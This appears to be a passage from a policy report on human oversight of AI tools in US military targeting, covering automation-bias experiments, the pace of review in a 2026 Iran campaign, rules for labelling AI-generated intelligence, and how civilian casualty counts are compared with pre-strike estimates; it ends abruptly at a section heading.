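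According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bipartisan bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law. Such a rule might have caught the error when software mistook a bakery for a weapons store. It is not clear that the rule would also apply to estimates of how many civilians are nearby.

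If the analyst and the tool disagree, the analyst should record both figures, the reason for choosing one, and who chose it. The analyst should then refer doubtful cases to someone who can act on them, for example by ordering another drone flight or delaying the strike. A more senior officer with the same video and the same deadline adds very little. The unit should decide in advance when to refer a case, for instance whenever either figure would change who must approve the strike.

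| Step | Record that would prove it | Record that would not |
|---|---|---|
| See the source data and its date | A log showing that the analyst opened the image, with the time of capture | A link to the image in the file |
| See the tool's uncertainty | The range or probability saved with the estimate, and the tool's tested limits | A single number |
| Make an independent check | The analyst's own figure, saved before the tool's answer appeared, and its source | A ticked box marked "verified" |
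| Record disagreement | Both figures, with a reason and a name | The final figure alone |
| Refer doubtful cases upward | The question, the reply and what changed, all with times | The commander's approval of the strike |

A reviewer can also use a log of disagreements to test the whole unit. Suppose earlier trials found that a tool gets 5 per cent of its figures materially wrong, and analysts have accepted 100 figures in a row unchanged. If the trials were representative, the chance that the tool made no errors in those 100 cases is only about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100), so the analysts have almost certainly let some through. A high rate of changes can also be a sign of poor oversight, because analysts who distrust the tool may be replacing correct figures with worse ones.

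### Experiments on people who check machines

People have died both when crews trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an error, and the crews worked in an organisation that favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer under extreme stress. Researchers call this kind of mistake algorithm aversion.

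Kahn and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They answered, received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds, participants got no advice.

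People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects. If it holds for analysts, a brief introduction to an AI tool could make them more trusting, but more training could then make them more careful.

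But the upper end of that curve is based on only the 25 people, out of 9,000, who answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The results on skill at the task may be more dependable. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This is another reason for analysts to keep making some estimates by hand.

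In May 2025, the follow-up study gave the same task to people much closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from the first experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent.

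These percentages make both groups look better than they were, because they include the rounds in which the AI was right. The study's statistical model gives a more useful comparison, since it covers only rounds with wrong advice. The estimated chance of following that advice was 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

The study is better evidence about automation bias than about the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. It reports that both groups did this in about 45 per cent of the rounds, but that figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers nearly as many, 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected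 the advice.

Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets did better because of their military and AI training, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also scored higher in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public, who were choosing between two answers and so did barely better than chance. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But they were volunteers, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

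Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random to both kinds of adviser. A headquarters that tells its analysts a tool has "passed testing" may therefore make them more likely to accept a kind of wrong count that the test never covered. It would be better to tell them which houses and hours the testers tried.

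Automation bias may be worse in a real estimate than in the experiments. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the Maven Smart System puts a box around an object as the user looks at it. The AI in the experiments was also wrong in about half of the rounds, which a participant might notice. Good tools fail much less often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen a tool get 200 houses right has little reason to expect a mistake about House A.

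The experiments also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because a machine gave no warning. The second error matters most for that house, and it happens if the software finds nobody at home and the analyst never looks. Neither experiment involved a language model, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. This supports putting effort into the independent check rather than into getting explanations from the tool.

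### How much time the Iran strikes left

The pace of the 2026 war against Iran raised doubts about whether anyone had enough time to check the estimates. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Wilbanks and Chappell. Responsible Statecraft and CSIS both say the forces struck that many.

In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a different figure in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. Wilbanks and Chappell report that he said a government version of Grok had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". This figure may cover four days other than the first four, or only the strikes for which staff used Grok. If both figures describe the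 start of the war, the pace fell sharply after the first day.

The table shows the average time per target, first for the whole force and then for 20 teams that share the work equally. Twenty is an assumption, because the real number of teams isn't public.

| Reported pace | One target every | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
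| The other 1,000 in the next 72 hours, if both figures cover the same start | 259 seconds | 86 minutes |

All 20 teams would have to work around the clock, which would take 40 teams on 12-hour shifts. Twenty-nine minutes is probably enough to open the source data, look at the tool's range and compare the count with a recent report. It is not enough to trace residents' phones, which could take Israeli officers in Gaza more than an hour. Spending one hour on each target would require 42 teams working throughout the first day.

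The average time per target also doesn't show whether teams spent more time on the harder cases. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets had no civilians nearby and needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed. Twenty teams have 28,800 minutes between them in a day. The 800 simple cases would take 4,000 of those minutes, leaving 124 for each of the other 200. If the teams instead gave every target the same time, House A and a radar station in the desert would each get about 29 minutes.

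More importantly, the figures show when forces selected or struck the targets, not when anyone reviewed them. Staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets months earlier, especially fixed sites such as air bases, with a full estimate for each. In that case, the 86-second interval between strikes has little to do with how long an analyst spent on an estimate. Some "distinct targets" may also have been separate buildings on one base that shared an estimate.

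Preparing estimates early gives analysts more time, but the estimates can go out of date. One made carefully in October can be badly wrong by the end of February if a family has moved in. The strike on the school in Minab, during the same opening period, illustrates the danger of old data. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, the most recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon has not published a completed investigation. For targets prepared in advance, the overseer's most important task on the day of the strike is to find out what has changed since the estimate was made.

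Stanley's statement to Congress doesn't make clear how long reviews took. He credited the Maven Smart System and a related data platform with helping forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and with compressing "targeting timelines from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different stages of the work, but he did not define either. "Seconds" could describe how quickly software passes a target's location to a pilot, without shortening the analyst's review. No public evidence establishes that American reviews in Iran were as short as the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described for Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews are probably wrong even for Lavender.

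A reviewer with access can replace most of this guesswork with three facts about a given day: how many qualified analysts were on shift, how many estimates they completed or updated, and when they opened and closed each one. If an analyst closed 40 estimates in an hour, that would be strong evidence against meaningful oversight, unless all 40 were for the same base.

### Whether a responsible human is enough

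American commanders and officials mostly answer these worries by saying that a person is in charge. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, military leaders distinguish between AI that supports the steps from finding a target to striking it and AI that controls them, and they insist that people still make the final decision. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he was confident there was a human in the loop during strikes.

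Commanders who will have to answer for a strike have a strong reason to ask questions, and they may know things that no rule anticipates. A fixed minimum of 30 minutes per target, for example, would make no sense if a missile crew were about to fire on a town. Software can also give people more time to think. Stanley recalled that before Project Maven, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Analysts that tired are not a reliable safeguard either. In *Losing the Loop*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano consider human judgment "active, visible, and attributable" when a system only analyses data and makes recommendations, but they are more concerned about systems with greater autonomy.

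Critics reply that a person can be present and responsible without having checked anything. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was almost certainly the hearing for which *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the coverage, gives the central question as whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

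Those three tests are more useful to a reviewer than the phrase "human in the loop", because a person can pass one and fail another. The commander who reads "2" for House A may have full authority and half an hour, but no information about the neighbours' children. An analyst who has seen the children on video may have no power to delay the aircraft. ARI, an American advocacy group, asks Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to guarantee operators enough time and information for genuine judgment, but does not specify how much.

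Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the official view assumes a human will later correct errors in decision-support tools, so people tend to treat those errors as tolerable. If each person in the chain expects the next to check, perhaps nobody will. Dorsey also argues that a steady supply of numbers from software encourages commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation, though she accepts that the habit is older than AI, citing the casualty cut-off value. Wilbanks and Chappell fear that oversight will become "a procedural formality" if operators lose the skill and confidence to question what they see. They also doubt that someone who approves a final output without looking at the data behind it exercises meaningful control.

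The critics seem to be right about the principle. The cadets in the West Point study knew what they were looking for and had given their own answer first, yet they still gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong. The critics have shown much less about what happened in the Iran war. The pace makes hurried approval plausible, but no public log records how analysts reviewed any of those estimates, and officials have not released evidence to support their own confidence.

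To help settle the matter, a command could give its analysts 50 old estimates, ten with a planted error such as a wrong occupancy figure, and have them work at the pace of a real campaign. If they caught nine of the ten errors at 30 minutes per estimate but only three at 90 seconds, the command would know roughly how fast it could go before approval became a formality. Nobody appears to have published such a test for casualty estimates.

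## Telling readers that a report was produced only by AI

An analyst who doesn't know that software counted the people in House A has little reason to question the figure. The 2024 framework had a separate clause on reports that AI produced alone, but that clause ended with the rest of the framework in June 2026. Directives for the intelligence agencies address some of the same issues, and at least one agency labels such reports.

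### What the 2024 clause required

The White House barred agencies from issuing a report or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless it carried "sufficient warnings" for readers to recognise this.

"Solely" is the hardest word to apply, because every AI output depends on input that AI did not produce. A count of people, for example, is based on drone video. If such input took a report outside the clause, the clause would have covered almost nothing. The sensible reading is that a report was AI-only if a model produced everything in it, regardless of the input.

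Under the White House's definition, labelling was "sufficient" if readers could recognise from it that AI alone had produced the report. A line such as "this product may contain AI-generated content" would have failed, because readers could not tell whether a person had also worked on the report. A code that only the issuing agency understood would also have failed. The banner "produced entirely by AI" would have been enough, even without the name of the model, the date of the image or the tool's error rate.

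The clause also applied only to reports that an agency disseminated, so a count that stayed on the screen of the analyst who ran the tool needed no warning. It is less clear whether the clause covered the yellow boxes that the Maven Smart System draws around objects, since many people may see them. A box on a map probably isn't a report, but a message that software writes from the box and sends to another headquarters probably is.

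An agency that warned readers a report was produced only by AI still had to follow the clause on casualty estimates. If the report gave the number of people in House A and an analyst used that number in an estimate, the agency needed the label, the test records and a trained overseer.

### Why AI-only intelligence was also high-impact

The White House presumed AI to be high-impact if an agency used it as "a sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis". Finished intelligence is analysed and reviewed reporting that agencies issue to decision-makers.

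The framework gives no specific reason for this entry, but the general definition of high-impact AI suggests one. Readers take finished intelligence as an agency's considered view and assume that a person weighed the sources. If nobody did, the model's output becomes a principal basis for the reader's decisions, including decisions about strikes that could kill people.

The clause required the agency to warn readers, while the presumption that a use was high-impact required it to follow the minimum practices. An agency that labelled every report but never tested the model would have complied with the clause but not with those practices. The presumption was narrower in one respect, because it covered only finished analysis. An automatic message about a single detection needed a warning but was not presumed high-impact, though it could still have met the general definition of high-impact.

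### Four reports about House A

Suppose a model counts two people in an image of House A, and software writes a report of the count and sends it to a headquarters before anyone has read it. The clause clearly covered this kind of report.

The clause probably applies even if an officer skims the AI's draft for 20 seconds and presses "send". The agency might argue that the report no longer rests solely on AI, but the officer has added no evidence, so the contents still come entirely from the model. A reviewer should ask whether the officer looked at anything besides the draft. If the officer opened the image and counted the people, the figure also has a human basis, which correcting the spelling would not provide.

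Suppose an analyst writes three paragraphs about the storehouse and its neighbours from several sources, but the statement that two people live in House A is based on one AI detection. The clause did not cover this report, because most of it did not come from AI. This was a serious gap, since the estimate of civilian harm depends on that statement. Yet the clause would probably have covered a one-line report that gave only the AI count, even if the analyst had typed every word.

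The least certain case is a language model's summary of 40 reports written by people, which an agency issues without anyone reading it. The clause probably applied because, as with drone video, every sentence the reader sees came from the model, including any that misstates a report. But an agency could reasonably have argued that the summary was based on human reporting, since human reports contain judgments in a way that video does not.

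### What the intelligence directives require now

American intelligence agencies probably still have to disclose their use of AI, with wide exceptions. No equivalent public rule seems to exist for military staff outside those agencies.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the 18 members of the intelligence community and sets their common standards. Several members are part of the Pentagon, but the staff who plan strikes at a regional command are not normally members. The closest match to the lost clause is ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, which Avril Haines signed three days before President Biden left office. It requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when the data they are given was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI.

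This duty covers far more than AI-only reports, but the notice can be less informative. An "AI-assisted" watermark on every product would seem to satisfy the duty, though readers could not tell which products a person had checked. Agencies can also leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The duty does not cover free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

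| Report about House A | 2024 clause on AI-only reports | 2024 presumption of high impact | Notice under Directive 505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Covered | Yes, if finished intelligence | Required |
| AI draft that a person skims and sends | Probably covered | Doubtful, since AI was not the sole means of sending it | Required |
| Human text with one AI detection | Not covered, unless the detection was all it contained | No | Required if the detection substantially influenced the report |
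| Unread AI summary of human reports | Probably covered | Yes, if finished intelligence | Required |

Directive 505 is probably still in force, though this is unconfirmed. ODNI wrote it partly to advance the goals of NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, so it might count as the "associated guidance" that the White House rescinded in June 2026. But it cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority, not NSM-25, and the duty to inform recipients makes sense without the framework. The Trump administration also left that duty in place when it amended the directive in 2025 to reflect the president's orders on diversity and gender.

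Public lists do not establish whether Directive 505 is still in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes it but is undated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* marks some other directives as withdrawn but not this one. However, the latest change it records is from March 2025.

The old clause may also survive in a risk management framework. ODNI ordered the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write one that included, at a minimum, the 2024 restrictions on AI use. A reviewer at an intelligence agency should check whether the officer issued the framework and whether anyone withdrew or changed it after June 2026.

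Congress may add a firmer rule. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section headed "Clear labeling of artificial intelligence outputs for targeting workflows", though it is unconfirmed whether the negotiated defence bill kept that section.

### Older standards on sources and quality

Two directives from 2015 do not mention AI but still require disclosure of much of what a reader would need to know about its use. Neither depends on NSM-25.

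ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) calls on analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and to state how old and how complete the information is. A model that counts people is a method in any ordinary sense, so a report that relies on the count without mentioning the model does not meet the standard.

Analysts should also separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. AI blurs this distinction because a model's inferences can look like information. For example, "two people present" is an inference from shapes in an image. A report that lists this count as a fact, next to the time and place of the image, is misleading even if the count is right.

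Under the directive's rules on uncertainty, a report should give the likelihood of an event and, separately, the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. An AI-only report has no analyst whose confidence it could give. Software could turn a model's score of 0.9 into "very likely", the directive's term for 80 to 95 per cent, and the reader would think that a person had considered the matter. The phrase is justified only if tests have shown that the model is well calibrated.

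ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, requires an endnote for each specific part of the analysis that depends on a source. The note must give the source's originator, an identifier, the title and the date, and describe the source's quality. This suits the report with one AI detection much better than the 2024 clause did, because the duty applies to each statement rather than to the whole report.

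But the directive has gaps too. It applies only to types of product that the agencies have designated, and it defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". An AI-only report that nobody reviewed might therefore escape the sourcing rules, even though it needs them most. And in urgent military operations, an agency may issue a report without its full sources and add them up to 30 days later, possibly four weeks after the strike.

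A newer standard under Directive 206, dated 2 December 2024, covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research says the standard treats AI tools as sources whose reliability the reader must be able to assess. But the standard is about public and commercial information, so an analyst who would have to cite a model run on commercial satellite images might not have to cite the same model run on secret drone video.

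### What agencies do

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery, has described its practice in the most detail. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in June 2025 that it now puts every AI-generated product in a template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He suggested that no other American intelligence agency was routinely doing this.

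Those words are the only public part of the label, since the agency would not release an image of the template or its full text. Whitworth said the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image or only handled the dissemination. If a person counted the people in House A and software only sent out the result, the count is as good as that person's work. But if software did the counting, a reader needs to know how well it performs on family homes at night.

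Whitworth's label would clearly have met the 2024 clause when applied to a report he called "100 percent machine-generated". The label may be less clear on products that mix human and machine work. The agency's software fills in the label from information about each product, so a reviewer should ask what changes an entry from machine to human. If opening the file is enough, the officer who skims for 20 seconds would cause an AI-only report to be labeled as human work.

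He said commanders, the defence secretary and the president could use the label to assess the product and ask further questions. That is a good reason for the label, but a fully automatic report has no author to answer those questions. For the label to serve its purpose, the agency has to name somebody who can open the image and answer them.

No comparable label from the CIA, the National Security Agency or the Pentagon's own staff appears to be public. These organizations may well have internal labels, since Directive 505 applied to both agencies and to the Pentagon's intelligence components. It is also unclear whether counts from the Maven Smart System carry a warning, because the director's account concerns NGA's template and the Pentagon's AI office runs Maven.

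*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, by the data company Babel Street, reproduces the December 2024 standard's sample citation for generative AI. The citation begins "TalkXYZ platform was used, with the following prompt", and gives the whole prompt, a request for a report on the history of Beijing. Including the prompt lets a reader see what the analyst did and didn't ask for. But the example does not give the model's version, and the same platform may run a different model a month later.

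### How a warning disappears

A label helps only the people who see it. In this invented chain, everyone behaves reasonably and the warning never reaches the commander.

1. A model counts two people near House A in night-time video. Software issues a report that there are two people at the house, inside a border reading "machine-generated".
2. An intelligence analyst cites the report in a longer assessment of the town. The endnote gives the agency, the report's number, its title and its date, and describes the source as "recent imagery reporting". The border stays behind with the original.
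3. Someone prepares a less secret copy of the assessment for the headquarters and reduces the endnote to the report's number.
4. A targeting officer writes "two occupants at night, per national intelligence" in the target file.

The estimate analyst had been using the regional table, which gives eight people in each house at night. Two people "per national intelligence" looks like a better figure, so the analyst uses it for House A, although eight people sleep there. The night estimate falls from 7 to 3, below the cut-off value of 5, so the attack is no longer restricted to daytime.

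Nobody in this chain would have broken the 2024 clause, because the original report carried its warning and neither the assessment nor the target file rested solely on AI. Directive 505 is better in principle, because it would also have required a notice on the assessment, which AI substantially influenced. It also requires agencies to keep AI outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". But neither duty clearly binds the officer who writes the target file.

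ODNI's sourcing rules could have stopped the loss at the second step. For an intelligence report, analysts must take their description of a source from the source itself and explain any substantial change. A border around the page gives them no description to copy, but if NGA had written "machine count, not checked by a person" in the report's own description of its quality, the analyst would have had to repeat those words.

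The third step is harder to fix, because agencies may cut sourcing from less secret copies. They must keep the full version, so an investigator can use the report's number to find the original and see the warning. That helps after a strike, but it doesn't help the commander beforehand. An agency could partly solve this by putting the warning in the number, for example by starting the number of every machine-generated report with the same letters. The directive lets agencies keep certain identifiers when they remove everything else.

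When labels are lost, one mistaken count can also seem to be confirmed by several sources. Suppose two other documents repeat the count from the assessment, and a language model then summarises all three and writes that "several sources" counted two people in House A. All three documents rely on the same machine count, so their agreement is not further evidence that it is correct. A reviewer who finds the same occupancy figure in several documents should trace each figure to its origin before treating the documents as separate evidence.

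### Whether labels help readers

No public experiment seems to have tested whether a "machine-generated" label makes intelligence analysts more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from Kahn and Horowitz's aircraft experiments, because the description of the adviser worked as a kind of label.

The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. So people in a fairly similar line of work do respond to such descriptions, but this does not show that the descriptions improve their judgment.

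The result applies only partly to intelligence reports. The cadets saw the description and the advice together, while an analyst preparing an estimate may see only the figure, in a document several steps removed from the labelled one. The experiment also compared two descriptions of an adviser, whereas intelligence readers usually see either a label or no label. Once readers are used to seeing labels on other reports, they might assume that people had more of a role in an unlabelled report than they did.

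Experimenters could test the labels directly by giving analysts a set of occupancy reports, some with planted errors, and randomly assigning each analyst no label, a plain label or a detailed one. They should mainly measure how many wrong figures the analysts catch and how many correct ones they reject. If they measured only trust, a label that lowered trust in every figure would look like a success. The test would need about 93 analysts in each group, each judging one wrong report, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 30 to 50 per cent of errors caught.

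### What an adequate flag would contain

The 2024 clause set a low minimum. For a figure that may affect a strike, an adequate flag would be more like this invented one:

> An AI model (registry number 0412, version 3) counted 2 people at House A at night, using drone video from Sunday 1 March, 02:00 to 03:00. No person has checked the count. The model cannot detect people indoors, and its count was too low for 21 of 60 similar test houses. The imagery duty officer can answer questions. This notice should stay with the figure.

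Giving the registry number saves space because ODNI ordered agencies to record each of their AI models in a central registry, and a reader with access to it could use the number to find the full documentation. The version matters because a test of version 2 may reveal little about version 3.

The endnote should give the date and hour of the video, not of the report. Software can produce a report today from six-week-old footage, and an endnote with only today's date would make the figure look current. Readers can also use the hour to judge whether the count applies to the planned time of attack.

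The flag gives test results on similar houses instead of the model's own confidence score. "Too low in 21 of 60" is easy to understand and shows that the test was small. A score of 0.9 would look more precise, but readers could use it only if they knew how well calibrated the model was.

The description of human checks has to be specific, because "human reviewed" could mean anything from a new count to a quick look. "A second analyst counted the people in the same video" would be accurate, and readers could infer from it that the second analyst could not see indoors either.

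The last line matters most for the chain of documents, but an instruction alone probably won't work. It is safer to store the notice as part of the figure, so that copying "2" into a target file also copies the notice. If the software can't do that, the estimate form could have a required field for the origin of each occupancy figure, with "unknown" as an option. An analyst who has to select "unknown" for House A may well try to find out where the figure came from.

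### The case against labels

A label that appears on nearly everything soon stops attracting attention, which is a good argument against plain banners and for detailed flags. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 machine-generated counts in a day, ten of them wrong, and has time to check 20. If all 100 carry the same banner, staff can only choose at random and will find about two of the errors. If flags give the date of each image, and six of the errors come from the 20 oldest images, staff who check those 20 will find six.

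The opposite worry is that a label makes people doubt sound reports. A hurried commander may dismiss a machine's correct count of 24 people in House A because no human produced it, and people would die as a result. The label should therefore describe what the machine and the staff did, without calling the result unreliable. A rule that machine counts may raise an estimate but not lower it would also require staff to check again before dismissing the count.

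Some officials will object that a detailed flag reveals too much to an ally, or to an enemy who captures the file. This is a fair reason to leave out the model's name or the type of sensor, and Directive 505 allows this. It is a much weaker reason to leave out the words "machine count, not checked by a person", because they reveal almost nothing about how the system works.

An agency that knows its tool undercounts families indoors might also use the label as an excuse, sending the counts anyway and pointing to the warning if something goes wrong. The reader at a headquarters usually has less time than the agency to check the counts, and often cannot open the original video. If the agency's own tests show that the tool undercounts people in a third of similar houses, the agency should probably not send the figure for use in an estimate until someone has checked it.

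## Comparing estimates with what happened after the strike

After an attack on the storehouse, staff could check the estimate by finding out how many people had been in the two houses and how many were hurt. The American military has a process for counting civilian casualties, but it mainly establishes whether an operation harmed civilians and does not routinely compare the result with the estimate.

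### How a report of harm becomes an official count

After a strike, a battle damage assessment covers what the weapon did to the target. A separate civilian harm assessment usually begins with a report that civilians were hurt, which may come from an aircrew, a journalist, a relative or a group such as Airwars.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes how the military assesses reports of civilian harm. Staff first look for an American operation near the reported time and place, and may recommend dropping the case if they find none. Otherwise, a unit that was not directly involved gathers what it can from planning records, drone video, witnesses and news reports. It then decides whether American forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. The commander can order a fuller investigation, and new information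 can reopen a closed case.

"More likely than not" is a fairly low standard of proof, but adding up the cases that meet it does not give the most likely total. Suppose ten strikes each had a 40 per cent chance of having killed two civilians. The expected number of deaths is eight, but the official count is zero because none of the strikes meets the standard. Cases that barely meet it push the count too high, because their deaths are counted in full.

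The bigger problem in grading estimates is that the process depends on reports. If the estimate was 7 and nobody was hurt, there is nothing to report, so no one learns that the estimate was too high. An estimate of zero looks correct if a whole family dies and no one is left to report it. Closed cases therefore cannot give the average error of all estimates.

The comparison also has to include the injured, because a casualty estimate includes both deaths and injuries. The department accepts that its April 2025 attack on Yemen's Ras Isa port killed 80 civilians and injured 171, so the forecast, which is not public, should be compared with a total of 251.

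### The official count for 2025

The department counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by American operations in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen that April. It counted two killed and two injured for 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

For the strike near Saada, which hit a migrant detention centre, the department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because only its figures add up to the published totals.

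Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports at least 224 people killed in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign, 71 more than the official count. The two counts are close where they cover the same event. Airwars found at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, against the official 80, and its first count in Sanaa was slightly below the official five. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from incidents the department has not accepted. The department was still assessing 15 of them in February 2026, along with three reports from Somalia.

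Several other kinds of death are missing:

- **Strikes on boats.** CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count leaves out deaths from attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The responsible command assessed that it had caused no civilian casualties, and the department refers readers to the legal definitions of civilians and combatants.
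- **Nigeria and Syria.** Airwars points out that the department recognised no harm from the strikes it had declared there in 2025.
- **Other countries' weapons.** The count covers only weapons that American forces operated. If an ally dropped a bomb on the strength of an American AI tool's output, any deaths would not appear.

The department says its counts differ from outside counts because the methods and information differ. It has planning records and secret intelligence, whereas some outside groups interview witnesses and others rely heavily on the media. Each side has an advantage, but witnesses are hard to replace for establishing how many people were inside a building. Because the area was contested, the units involved in the three Yemen strikes did not visit the sites or interview anyone. They used intelligence, imagery and public sources, some of which may have the same gaps as the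 estimates made before the strikes.

Disagreement over who was a civilian also affects the count. The Intercept (2019) described a man killed in Somalia whom the military classed as a terrorist, although the military apparently had not linked him to the armed group al-Shabaab. Official counts can change years later. In 2025, Africa Command used new methods to re-examine video of a 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, and accepted that a teenage boy had died, in addition to the woman and child it had already acknowledged.

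### What has to be on record to blame an AI input

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said later that month that Project Maven's image recognition had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted responsibility and sent his family a letter of condolence.

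For Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reporters asked the military whether AI had contributed to the strike. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first answer is weak evidence if nobody checked for AI use, and Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

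A complete record might have shown that the software was not at fault. Moore described a tool for finding threats, not for counting bystanders, and the estimation method leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict. The car may have been labelled correctly and the estimate calculated correctly, even though al-Rawi died.

To tell such cases apart, a unit would have to save the following before each strike.

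| Saved before the strike | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The tool, its version and its settings | Which test results apply |
| The original image or video, with its time | Whether the tool misread good data or correctly read old data |
| The tool's figure and the figure the analyst used | Whether the error came from the tool or the analyst |
| The figure from the regional table | Whether the estimate would have been better without AI |
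| The weapon, aiming point and hazard area | How much of the error had nothing to do with occupancy |

The regional figure is the easiest to forget. Suppose the daytime attack in the invented example kills or injures 15 people, although the estimate was 2. Investigators learn that 16 people were in House A. The formula gives 13 with that figure, so the wrong occupancy accounts for 11 of the 13 unforeseen casualties, and the other two have some other cause, such as debris. If an AI tool reported two people in the house, it was clearly wrong and in one sense caused the error. But removing the tool would not have prevented any casualties, because the regional table also gives two and the estimate would have been the same.

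### The school in Minab

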